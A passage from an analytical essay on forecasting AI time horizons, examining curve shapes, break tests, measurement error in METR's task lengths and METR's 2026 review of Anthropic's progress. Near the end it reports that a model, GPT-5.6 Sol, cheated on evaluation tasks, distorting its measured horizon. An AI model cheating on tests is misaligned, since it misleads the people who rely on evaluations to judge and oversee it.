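where $\theta_j$ is the AI model's ability and $b_i$ is the task's difficulty. The third quantity, $a_i$, is the task's discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates strong from weak. A question that everyone answers correctly has almost none.

Ability scores normally have no natural unit. Moss supplied one by assuming that a task's expected difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time humans take. Tasks of the same length are not equally hard, so Moss also added a random amount to each task's difficulty. This variation is large. According to Moss, a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for an AI as an average task 4.7 times as long.

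Ability in turn depends on the release date, again with a random amount for each AI model, and the form of this dependence determines the shape of growth. If ability rises in a straight line, horizons grow exponentially. Moss tried a straight line and three alternatives: a quadratic, a power law that can bend either way, and an S-curve that levels off. By Moss's count, the straight line has two parameters, the quadratic and the power law have three each, and the S-curve has four. Moss used METR's TH1.1 results up to GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025.

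All four curves fitted about equally well. Their leave-one-out scores differed by at most about six points, and their Brier scores (the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the result) were all 0.067. Always predicting 50% would give 0.25. But the curves reached long horizons at quite different times. The table gives mean dates for the 50% horizon, with 95% intervals in brackets. Moss took the 125-year threshold from the AI Futures Project's work on automated coders.

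| Shape of ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (exponential horizon) | September 2028 (March 2028–May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031–October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027–October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028–March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027–January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028–January 2033) |
| Levels off | almost never | almost never |

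The linear and quadratic means are ten months apart for a one-month horizon and 31 months apart for a 125-year horizon. Each interval is valid only if its own shape is right, so a forecaster who is unsure of the shape needs a wider range than any single row gives. Moss adds that all the intervals are too narrow anyway, because the analysis treats METR's human times as exact.

The choice of shape affects the forecast more than a large disagreement about how capable current AI models are. Moss argued that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because METR makes too little allowance for unusually hard tasks. Kwa disputed that reading of METR's method, and a statistician who works with METR reported a similar Bayesian model whose 80% horizons were about twice as long as METR's. Yet on Moss's figures, adopting the shorter horizons delays reaching the 125-year threshold by only about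 0.9 years on the superexponential curves and 1.7 years on the exponential.

A six-point difference is not obviously small. Taken at face value, it means the best statistical model gave the left-out results about 400 times the probability that the worst did. Sivula and colleagues' finding about standard errors is one reason to be cautious about that number. Another is that the shape of the trend may have had little influence on the scores. If Moss left out one task result at a time, as is usual, the same AI model's other results stayed in and determined its ability almost regardless of the trend, so nearly equal scores were to be expected. Leaving out whole AI models, or all the latest ones, would have been a stronger test of the shapes.

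The number of task results can overstate how much data there is. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) analyzes 228 tasks and 26 AI models, with several attempts by a model at each task it was given. If those attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts by one model at one task should have been all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%, so repeat attempts add much less information than the same number of independent attempts would. Even perfect information about every task would provide only one point per AI model for estimating the shape of growth.

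Nguyen and Fithian instead used cross-validation to find better estimates of the horizons. They held out whole families of related tasks, because a task is too easy to predict when a near-copy of it remains in the fit. For some AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, their best estimates fell outside METR's published intervals. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR had considered it fairly unlikely that more complex statistical models would produce such estimates. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates do not use release dates, and they say explicitly that they are not challenging the exponential trend.

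### A singularity date that stayed where Moss put it

Moss also tried a curve with a finite-time singularity. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a distribution of values considered plausible in advance, and updates it to a posterior using the data. The posterior for the singularity's date hardly differed from the prior, so Moss concluded that the data were uninformative about the date.

A forecast made with this curve would therefore return whatever date the forecaster had put in, while appearing to come from METR's measurements. Moss let AI coding tools choose the priors, judged them reasonable, and did not check how other priors would change the results, reasoning that there was plenty of data. That is probably fair for most of the statistical model, but it can't be for the singularity date, which was determined entirely by the prior.

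The result is not evidence against a singularity. A flat response means that early and late singularity dates explained the data equally well, and a sufficiently late singularity looks like an exponential. However, the power law can represent either slowing or accelerating growth, and its fitted exponent indicated acceleration, so Moss found no support for a subexponential trend, at least with that curve.

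### The older models and the refit

Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's original paper, replied in the comments that Moss had left out useful evidence. Kwa expected most of the alternative shapes to fit the data going back to GPT-2 badly. He guessed that the straight line and a power law bending slightly upwards would fit the whole range best.

Moss then merged the old and new datasets and refitted all four shapes. Their scores moved closer together, to within about three points, and their Brier scores were all 0.064. Adding the older models therefore did not rule out the alternatives, though Kwa had expected it to. It did reveal a kink around the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mid-2024, which Moss says is hard to fit with a single smooth trend.

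That makes the near-tie harder to interpret. A leave-one-out score ranks only the curves an analyst has fit, and four curves can tie because they all miss the same feature. Moss considered a line with a break but did not fit one because the computation took too long. Korenblit, a data science student, later fit one and called the result a lean and not a clear win. Moss still preferred to use only the newer data, partly because the kink comes near the start of that data. That choice is reasonable for forecasting the next two years, but it leaves a backcast without the period in which the curves could have differed most.

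### Exponential against hyperbolic

In METR's original paper, Kwa and colleagues fitted linear, hyperbolic and exponential curves to the horizons of 12 frontier models since 2019. The exponential accounted for at least 96% of the variation in log horizon ($R^2 \geq 0.96$), whichever version of the data and method they used. The other two curves fitted poorly. Kwa and colleagues did not try curves with more parameters, partly because the exponential fitted well.

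METR's comparison does rule out a plain hyperbola, in which the horizon doubles only when the time left before the singularity halves. The horizon grew by a factor of 3,300, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3. A plain hyperbola through both points would reach infinity about 16 hours after o3's release. The comparison did not include the more flexible curve in *AI 2027*.

A high $R^2$ is also weaker evidence for a straight line than it seems. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of 12 evenly spaced, noise-free points from *AI 2027*'s central curve, covering the six years before its start, has an $R^2$ of 0.98. Nearly all the variation in such a series is the overall rise, which any increasing curve captures, and the bend accounts for very little of it. METR's $R^2$ of 0.96 could have come from exponential growth with some scatter or from mildly superexponential growth with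 slightly less.

The same weakness affects evidence for slower growth. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fits an S-curve to METR's time horizons and states in a footnote that the fit is in-sample because the dataset is so small.

### How long a series a bend needs

How much data would be enough? Suppose an analyst has $n$ AI models spaced evenly over $W$ years, and each log horizon differs from the true trend by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of $s$ doublings. The analyst fits

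$$\log_2 H = a + bt + ct^2$$

The growth rate in doublings per year is $b + 2ct$, so it changes by $2c$ every year. Exponential growth means that this change is zero. Least squares gives its standard error as

$$\text{SE}(2c) = \frac{2s\,(n-1)^2}{W^2}\sqrt{\frac{180}{n(n^2-1)(n^2-4)}}$$

Let $n$ be 12, as in METR's original series, and let $s$ be 0.7 doublings, which is roughly the scatter implied by an $R^2$ of 0.96 on a series that rises by almost 12 doublings. Part of this scatter is measurement error. In its note on limits, METR says its error bars have historically been about a factor of two each way, which corresponds to a standard deviation of around half a doubling. The rest is real variation between AI models released at similar times. With these values, the standard error is $4.64/W^2$.

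*AI 2027*'s curve implies how large a bend to look for. On such a curve, the yearly change in the growth rate equals the growth rate divided by the time left before the singularity, which is 3.75 years at the start. Each window in the table ends at that starting point, and the table uses the bend at the window's midpoint. The last two columns assume that the curve is exactly right.

| Window | True yearly change in growth rate | Standard error | Chance of a speed-up significant at the 95% level | Chance that growth seems to slow |
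|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.42 | 1.16 | 6% | 36% |
| 4 years | 0.29 | 0.29 | 17% | 16% |
| 6 years | 0.21 | 0.13 | 37% | 5% |

With two years of data, the standard error is almost three times the bend. The fitted curve would slow down more than a third of the time, even though the true curve was heading for infinity. Six years of data are much better, but an analyst would still miss the bend more than half the time.

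The error falls with the square of the window's length because a curve's departure from a straight line grows with that square. If the growth rate rises by $g$ a year over a window of $W$ years, the middle of the curve lies $gW^2/8$ doublings below a straight line between its ends. Tripling the window therefore makes a given bend nine times easier to measure. The gap is 0.21 doublings for the two-year window, well inside the scatter of a single AI model, and 0.94 for the six-year window, even though the bend there is only half as sharp.

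Testing more AI models helps far less, because the error falls only with the square root of the number of models. An analyst would need about 1,300 models to measure a bend over two years as precisely as with 12 models over six years.

Most of the evidence about shape therefore comes from the oldest models, whose horizons the AI Futures Project trusts least. Dropping GPT-2 and GPT-3 from METR's original series leaves about three years of data. Even with 12 models in those three years, the standard error would be 0.52, four times as large as over six years.

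Real releases are concentrated in 2024 and 2025, so the early part of the curve depends on three or four models, and an error in any of them can change the shape of the whole fit. This makes the shape harder to determine than in the example. However, the example overstates the effect of errors that all the models share, which move the whole curve up or down and affect its shape less.

The same arithmetic explains why Moss's singularity date did not move. Moss estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months for the exponential case, which is a growth rate of 2.8 doublings a year. If a singularity is five years from the middle of the window, that rate changes by 0.56 a year. The change is 0.28 if the singularity is ten years away and 0.14 if it is 20. With a standard error of 1.16, the data cannot distinguish these three cases from one another or from no singularity. Even with an error of 0.13, the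 data could barely separate ten years from 20.

Penalizing extra parameters doesn't solve this problem, and on short series it biases the choice toward a plain exponential. An extra parameter improves predictions on average only if the effect it describes is larger than the standard error of its estimate. In the table, the two are about equal at four years of data. With two years, a plain exponential would predict fresh measurements from the same period better than the quadratic by about 0.4 points on average, even if *AI 2027*'s curve were exactly true. An analyst who uses a predictive score to choose between them on two years of data will therefore tend to pick the exponential whether or not growth is exponential.

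## Whether a recent speed-up is a bend, a break or noise

Most claims that AI progress has recently sped up are based on about two years of data, which is too little to reveal a gentle bend. The evidence is usually a comparison of doubling times. In METR's January 2026 table, the doubling time depends on which models are included in the fit.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Doublings per year |
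|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 1.9 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 2.8 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 4.1 |

The pace appears to have more than doubled. Because the windows overlap, the 196-day doubling time already includes the fast recent models, so comparing separate periods would show an even larger change. From GPT-2's two seconds to GPT-4's 3.5 minutes, the horizon doubled 6.7 times in about four years, or once every 222 days. However, choosing the window with hindsight exaggerates the change.

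### Picking the window after seeing the data

Suppose horizons doubled every 196 days for six years, and companies released six models a year, each about 0.7 doublings above or below the trend at random. If an analyst fits a separate line to each year, the fitted rates will have a standard deviation of 0.84 doublings a year. The fastest of the six rates will average 2.9 doublings a year, a doubling time of 125 days, instead of the true 1.9. If the fastest year happens to be the latest, it will look like an acceleration even though the trend never changed.

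Starting a trend line in 2024 favors finding a speed-up in METR's data. The line leaves out the months between the two 2023 versions of GPT-4, when the measured horizon hardly changed, and begins from the low point at the end of that period.

Whether progress appears to speed up can also depend on where the data ends. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2, which was released two months earlier. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, this score did a lot to create the impression that progress was accelerating. GPT-5.4 then came out in March with a horizon of 5.7 hours, slightly shorter than GPT-5.2's.

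METR can partly answer the charge that it chose the 2024 starting date in hindsight. *METR Time Horizons Now 10x/Year* notes that METR's original paper already pointed out the faster pace since 2024, although only six models supported it at the time. Later models are therefore a fair test of that date. The horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest model when the original paper came out, to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later. It therefore doubled every 113 days, which is slower than every 89 days but much faster than every 196.

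### Three readings and what each predicts

The same points are compatible with a single exponential and a chance run of above-trend results, two exponentials joined at a break, or a smooth superexponential. The table shows each model's predictions for the year after Claude Opus 4.5. The superexponential is the curve from the earlier GPT-4 backcast, on which each doubling takes 12.5% less time than the last.

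| Reading | Doubling time, November 2025 | Doubling time, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One exponential, lucky run | 196 days | 196 days |
| Two exponentials with a break | 89 days | 89 days |
| Smooth superexponential | 89 days | 43 days |

If the recent speed-up is noise, later models should fall back towards the old trend line, so measured growth would be slower than one doubling every 196 days for a while. If it is a break, the new rate continues. If it is a bend, with superexponential growth, an analyst who refits the trend each year should find a shorter doubling time than the year before.

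Random variation between individual models is a poor explanation for the speed-up in METR's data. With 12 models spread evenly over two years and the same scatter of 0.7 doublings, the standard error of the growth rate is 0.32 doublings a year. The rate since 2024 is 2.2 doublings a year above the long-run rate, or about seven standard errors. That gap is too large to come from the choice of window, even with a generous allowance for it.

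An error that grows with task length could still produce a false speed-up, because it would affect all the newer models. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI, so raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models crossed most of the 2-to-30-minute range in 2024, which may explain part of that year's rapid growth. The finding doesn't explain why horizons kept doubling about every 113 days in 2025, when the best models were already past 30 minutes.

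The faster growth after a break may also be temporary, because the break may come from a one-time gain spread over several model releases. In that case, the line looks steeper until the gain runs out, then returns to its old slope at a higher level.

### How analysts fit and test a break

The usual break model is two straight lines that meet at a date $\tau$:

$$y(t) = a + bt + c\,\max(0,\ t-\tau)$$

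Here $y$ is the log horizon or the index score. The slope is $b$ before the break and $b + c$ after it. The analyst picks a break date $\tau$, fits the other three parameters by least squares, repeats this for many dates, and keeps the date with the smallest sum of squared errors.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tested for a break in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The analysis covered 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 but used only the 17 that set a new record. Epoch tried 5,000 break dates, avoiding both ends of the series. The best-fitting date was 8 April 2024, with a slope of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after it. Epoch's headline claim of a 90% acceleration comes from the ratio of those slopes, 1.85.

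A broken line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch compared the two using the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC). Both add a penalty for each parameter to a measure of misfit, and lower scores are better. The penalty per parameter is 2 for AIC and the natural logarithm of the number of points for BIC, which is 2.8 for 17 points. Epoch counted four parameters for the broken line, including the break date, and two for the straight line.

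| Model | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| One line | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Two lines with a break | 43.6 | 47.0 |

The broken line does better on both. Epoch converts the BIC difference into a Bayes factor of 5.7 in favor of a break, which is useful but not overwhelming evidence. A commenter on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post that fits a break to METR's horizons, suggests starting with subjective odds, such as 4 to 1 in favor of a single line. With Epoch's factor, those odds would become 1.4 to 1 in favor of a break, a probability of 59%.

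Counting the break date as one ordinary parameter may still overstate the evidence for a break, because it doesn't fully account for the search over dates. Even if the underlying trend is straight, the search picks the date where random scatter looks most like a break. Neighboring dates give almost identical fits, so 5,000 candidate dates might amount to only five independent tests. Five independent tests at the 5% level would still produce at least one false alarm 23% of the time. A direct check would be to simulate many straight series with the same scatter, run the whole search on each, and count how often the fit improves at least as much as it does in the real data.

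Epoch instead resampled its actual data 2,000 times. The broken line had the better AIC in 90% of the samples and the better BIC in about 80%. This shows that the result does not depend on one or two models. But if the original scores bend by chance, most resamples will bend as well, so the percentages aren't the probability that the break is real.

The resampling also leaves the size and date of the speed-up uncertain, with 90% intervals of 1.3 to 3.1 times for the size and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. Epoch found a smaller speed-up of 40% in METR's time horizons and put the break in October 2024.

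### Does a smooth curve do as well?

Epoch's broken line fits better than a straight line, but this does not show that progress changed abruptly, because Epoch did not compare the broken line with a smooth acceleration. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, which introduced the method behind the index, says that real accelerations may be more continuous than its single-break test assumes.

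Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight trend models in a rolling-origin test, adding one observation at a time. They were a single line, a line with an optional break, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning AI models, and five curves that bend upwards, including a quadratic and a hyperbola. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The main score was the average error on predictions up to six months ahead.

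On three of four measures (the ECI, METR's log horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks), separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. But several smooth curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

The winning model also benefits from hindsight. Each fit excluded later scores, but the analysts already knew that reasoning models would matter. A forecaster in June 2024, when Epoch's test on the ECI begins, had no such category, because OpenAI did not release the first reasoning model, o1-preview, until that September.

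The pace since the break is better evidence against a smooth bend. Epoch's more recent estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024, no faster than the 15.5 it found after April 2024. If the growth rate had climbed steadily, from 8.3 in the middle of Epoch's first period to 15.5 in the middle of its second, and kept climbing at that pace, it would have averaged about 17.5 since late 2024. The data fit a break to a new steady rate better, but they don't exclude a gentle bend, because the interval for the 15.5 estimate is 13 to 18.

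Epoch's table of scores also suggests that part of the 2024 speed-up was a jump. The best score rose 15 points in the eight months from GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 to o1 in December, a rate of almost 22 points a year. Over the next 11 months, up to Gemini 3 Pro, it rose at 12.7 points a year. Choosing with hindsight to split the series at o1 probably exaggerates the contrast. But the later pace is still about 50% faster than the pace before the break, so the jump doesn't account for the whole speed-up.

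### What changed in 2024

The speed-up may have begun too early for reasoning models, the most popular explanation, to have caused it. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* dates the break in METR's horizons to around February or March 2024, at least six months before o1-preview. Several models that did not reason at length were already on the faster trend.

A commenter experienced in this kind of regression warned that break dates are rarely robust. The post's author had already been refitting the lines thousands of times, each time with a random 20% of the data points removed, and began recording the break date from each refit. The middle 90% of the dates ran from the start of 2023 to about May 2024, a far wider range than the author expected. The author then fitted separate lines to models with and without long reasoning, including models that had not set records, and took the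 result as good evidence that reasoning was responsible for the speed-up.

Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers may have started earlier. Commenters pointed to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024. Some people suspected that Anthropic had trained it this way because it was unusually good at software engineering and kept up with o1 on such tasks without long reasoning. The post rules out reinforcement learning from human feedback, an older technique, because OpenAI had already used it in InstructGPT in 2022.

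Within the same few months, companies began using more reinforcement learning, training models to reason at length and giving them more computing power when they answer. A single break in one series can't show which of these changes contributed to it, and Epoch AI doesn't try to separate them.

Epoch's fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. This benchmark gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that companies had not focused their reinforcement learning on this kind of work. That fits the idea that the speed-up came from training on particular types of task. However, WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to reliably detect a break.

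If training on multi-step tasks caused the speed-up, Kwa and colleagues' warning about a one-time gain matters for forecasts. Such a gain would look like the jump in Epoch's scores in late 2024. Growth was also faster after the jump, so either the gain is still under way or something else also improved.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

In November 2026, METR reported evidence of another speed-up, this time at a single company, Anthropic. Its researchers had spent 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, examining the company's internal data. thezvi quotes METR's summary of what it saw, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR takes no payment for such work, although companies give it access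 to their models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. That range is the researchers' overall judgement, whereas the narrower statistical estimate of 1.9 comes only from Anthropic's version of the ECI.

The estimate depends heavily on models that outsiders cannot test. The Indian Express lists three recent ones, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. Another, called Unreleased 2022, dates from 2022. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 in its documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR got a higher figure because it included newer, unreleased Anthropic models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno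 a la IA* (2026).

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. METR says the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways. The removed material includes the detailed analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the removals make the work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap for going faster.

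### A second break, a jump or a bend

The 1.9 figure comes from treating October 2025 as a break. But measured growth would also be faster after that date if Anthropic's progress had been speeding up gradually, or if one model had been an unusually large step.

Claude Mythos, the first of a family larger than Anthropic's Opus models, is the obvious candidate for a large step. In thezvi's view, a one-time jump can't explain the speed-up, because the unreleased models that followed Mythos kept improving too quickly. Someone looking only at public models, thezvi writes, could argue that Mythos was such a jump and that the underlying pace never changed.

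dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, tried several ways of redrawing METR's graph with an AI model's help. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also matched the data quite well. That would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one. METR's line rises 29 points a year on Anthropic's index, which implies about 15 before October 2025. The alternative implies about 25 a year from now on, so a few more models could help to separate the two.

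Extrapolating backward gives evidence against a steady bend. The midpoint of METR's baseline period is around the end of 2024, and the midpoint of the year after that period is about 15 months later. If Anthropic's rate of progress rose at a constant pace and doubled between those dates, it would have been zero around September 2023, 15 months before the first date. But on Epoch's public index, the company's best score rose by more than seven points between Claude 2 in July 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024.

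A gentler bend, in which the rate of progress doubles every 15 months, avoids that absurdity. But it would make progress in late 2023 about half as fast as in the baseline period, while Epoch's scores rose at nearly equal rates, by 11.6 points a year from Claude 2 to Claude 3 Opus and 12.5 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. These figures favor a break or a jump in late 2025, but not strongly, because the uncertainty interval for Claude 2's score is 19 points wide.

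### Has the frontier sped up twice?

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of running comments that began that year, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist raised an objection based on Anthropic's steady pace through 2024. Writing after METR's report came out, nostalgebraist pointed out that the 2024 break in the frontier was a break in OpenAI's progress. Anthropic did not speed up until late 2025. That speed-up was also roughly twofold, and it is visible in the ordinary ECI without any internal models.

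On this account, each company sped up once, rather than the frontier doubling its pace twice. Anthropic may have got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. Nobody thought AI coding assistants caused the 2024 break, since they were not good enough then, so nostalgebraist sees little reason to think they caused such a similar break a year later.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes most of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in research, and Infobae reports that METR puts this share at about 80%, with a lot of uncertainty. Taken literally, that means Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without the extra help from AI. But METR also says that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the break began, so nostalgebraist's explanation of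 how it started could still be right.

The public evidence for the 80% is thin. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered these answers very weak evidence. Employees answered with little thought, and individual productivity is not the same as the company's rate of progress. McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up the research but says it's hard to tell by how much.

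METR also acknowledges that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. Naam similarly argues from OpenAI's data that horizons on the company's real research tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

METR also cautions that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate any speed-up measured against that window. If Anthropic's normal pace is 20% above its pace in those years, the speed-up falls from 1.9 times to about 1.6 times without any change in the recent data.

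If Anthropic sped up because it was catching up on a training method that OpenAI already had, its pace should level off at the new rate, as OpenAI's did after 2024, but if AI research assistance is the main cause, the pace should keep rising as the assistants improve. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would prevent this over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it is not confident in that conclusion.

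## How measurement can create or hide a bend

A speed-up on METR's chart can also come from the way METR measures. On a logarithmic scale, each measured horizon is the true one plus an error:

$$\log_2 H_{\text{measured}} = \log_2 H_{\text{true}} + e$$

The error $e$ is measured in doublings, and its effect on the trend line depends on how it varies between AI models. If $e$ is the same for all of them, the line moves up or down but keeps its slope. If $e$ grows in proportion to the logarithm of the horizon, the slope changes but a straight line stays straight. A bend appears when $e$ grows unevenly, for example because it affects only tasks longer than an hour.

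METR's tasks differ in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, or 13 doublings. In its note on limits, METR therefore argues that even timing errors that grow with task length would hardly change the doubling time. If the longest tasks appeared twice as long as they are and the error built up evenly, the slope would be only about 8% too steep. This argument is sound for the long-run slope, but it does little to rule out errors in the curvature.

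### Where the short and long tasks meet

The earliest part of the series depends on SWAA, METR's separate set of very short tasks. The model that stood in for GPT-3.5 passed nearly all of them, but GPT-3.5 failed nearly all of METR's other tasks, which start at about a minute and often take many steps. Some of that drop reflects the other tasks being much longer, and some may reflect the different kind of work. In METR's curve, all of it counts as an effect of length, and GPT-3.5's horizon comes out at about 30 seconds, at the edge of the gap in length between the two sets. A model that passed every short task and failed every long one would get a similar value, whether it was close to solving the long tasks or far from it.

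If the early horizon estimates are too high, early growth looks slower than it was, and later growth looks like an acceleration. If they are too low, they can hide a real acceleration.

METR is right that the fitted growth rate hardly depends on GPT-2's exact horizon. In a series of 12 models spaced evenly over six years, raising the first model's horizon from half a second to three seconds lowers the fitted rate by 0.18 doublings a year, or less than 10%. But it also raises the fitted yearly change in that rate by 0.24. *AI 2027*'s central curve implies a yearly change of only 0.21 over the same period, so uncertainty about GPT-2 alone is enough to create or hide a bend of that size.

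METR concedes in its note that SWAA is lower in quality than some easy benchmarks outside software, such as GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Without SWAA, the error bars would be very wide. Dropping the short tasks changes the horizons of models from GPT-4 onwards by less than 10%, so this problem mostly affects the oldest models.

### Nobody timed most of the longest tasks

At the other end of the series, METR often has no usable human times. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR uses an expert's estimate for 29% of the tasks in its current suite, because nobody completed them or the timings were unusable. METR writes in its note that most of the longer tasks are in this group. Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher, has pointed out that a consistent error in these estimates could make METR misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025.

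A twofold error in METR's length estimates for the longest tasks would be enough to create a bend or hide part of one. If the estimates were twice the true lengths, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon would be 160 minutes instead of 320, and the doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet would be 193 days, almost exactly the long-run rate, instead of 113. If the estimates were half the true lengths, the doubling time would be 80 days.

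Random errors in estimates of task length can cause a bend even when the estimates are right on average. In its March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, METR found that 80% of individual human times were within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the expert estimates were within a factor of four. The longest estimates are long partly because of errors that happened to push them up. The newest models' 50% horizons depend on the tasks with those estimates, so the horizons are probably overestimated, which looks like acceleration.

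METR tried two ways of measuring this effect. Capping every task's length at eight hours lowered recent models' horizons by 10 to 15% and affected older models less. The other method, SIMEX, adds extra noise to the task lengths, refits the horizons, and measures how much they change as the noise increases. It then extrapolates backwards to estimate the horizon with no noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, this gives 7 hours 38 minutes instead of 12 hours. The horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5 hardly change. The correction is very uncertain, and METR can't rule out any reduction from 0 to 60% for the best models.

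Other timing problems may hide acceleration. METR leaves out failed human attempts because people often failed for unrelated reasons. If people fail more often on long tasks, leaving out the failures makes those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that including failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%. This mostly changes the trend's level rather than its shape, since the difference between a 28% and a 47% increase is only 0.2 doublings.

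The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but a consistent error as large as the differences between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks. If it had, those people would have finished faster, making the hardest tasks look too short and recent growth look too slow. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data.

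### Running out of hard tasks

METR can estimate a model's 50% horizon accurately only if the suite includes enough tasks that the model often fails. The tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The current suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so horizon estimates for the best models depend increasingly on extending the fitted curve beyond the data.

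Suppose the longest tasks in a suite take 16 hours, and a model succeeds on 70% of them. METR's formula calculates the model's 50% horizon using $\beta$, the parameter that sets how quickly success falls with task length. The horizon is 43 hours with the typical $\beta$ of 0.86, and 87 hours if $\beta$ is 0.5.

A few careless failures on easy tasks can lower $\beta$, making the whole fitted curve shallower, because METR's model predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. Among the models METR checked, only Claude Opus 4.6 had a large drop in its 50% horizon, probably because it was closest to the limit of the suite. An error like this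 raises the 50% horizon at the end of the series, which looks like acceleration.

Cheating by models makes the newest estimates even less stable. In June 2026, METR reported that the horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could be 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR's trend since 2023, extended from Claude Opus 4.5, would put a model from that month at about 15 hours. The lowest value is slightly below the trend, which could indicate a slight slowdown. The middle value is 2.2 doublings above the trend, and the highest is more than four doublings above it, which could indicate an enormous acceleration.

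Dropping unreliable values causes a different problem. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable, so an analyst who follows its advice keeps GPT-5.4, at 5.7 hours, and drops Claude Mythos Preview, at 17.4 hours. Dropping only high values bends the end of the series downwards and can make steady growth look as if it is slowing.

METR's newer series has a higher ceiling. But Newsroom America reports that the tasks it adds are estimated to take people far longer, so the trend may depend even more on durations that nobody timed.

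### How much the fitting method matters

Until 3 March 2026, METR's program had a regularization term, a penalty on large values of $\beta$. The penalty made every success curve slightly too shallow, which tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. Removing it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, or 0.3 doublings, and affected earlier models less. The mistake had therefore made recent growth look somewhat too fast.

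In the March note, METR also fit the same results in other reasonable ways. One used the same slope $\beta$ for every AI model. Another allowed for occasional failures on easy tasks by capping the predicted success rate at 99.5%. Others used differently shaped curves, or smoothed the success rates without assuming a formula. For recent models, the alternatives lowered 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR then tested how well the methods predicted results on families of related tasks left out of the fit. The shared slope did best, which suggests that estimating a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information.

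The choice of tasks mattered as well. About 15% of the suite is public, and Claude Opus 4.6's horizon falls by 40% without those tasks. Most of the drop comes from a few machine-learning tasks in RE-Bench, including one that Claude Opus 4.5 never completed and Claude Opus 4.6 always did. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop happened because a few tasks can strongly affect the estimate.

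The table shows how these choices affect the apparent pace from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, released 346 days later. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stays at 60 minutes throughout, because the choices affect models of that age much less.

| Treatment of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard fit | 12.0 hours | 97 days |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours | 122 days |
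| Corrected for noisy task lengths | 7.6 hours | 118 days |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5.3 hours | 143 days |

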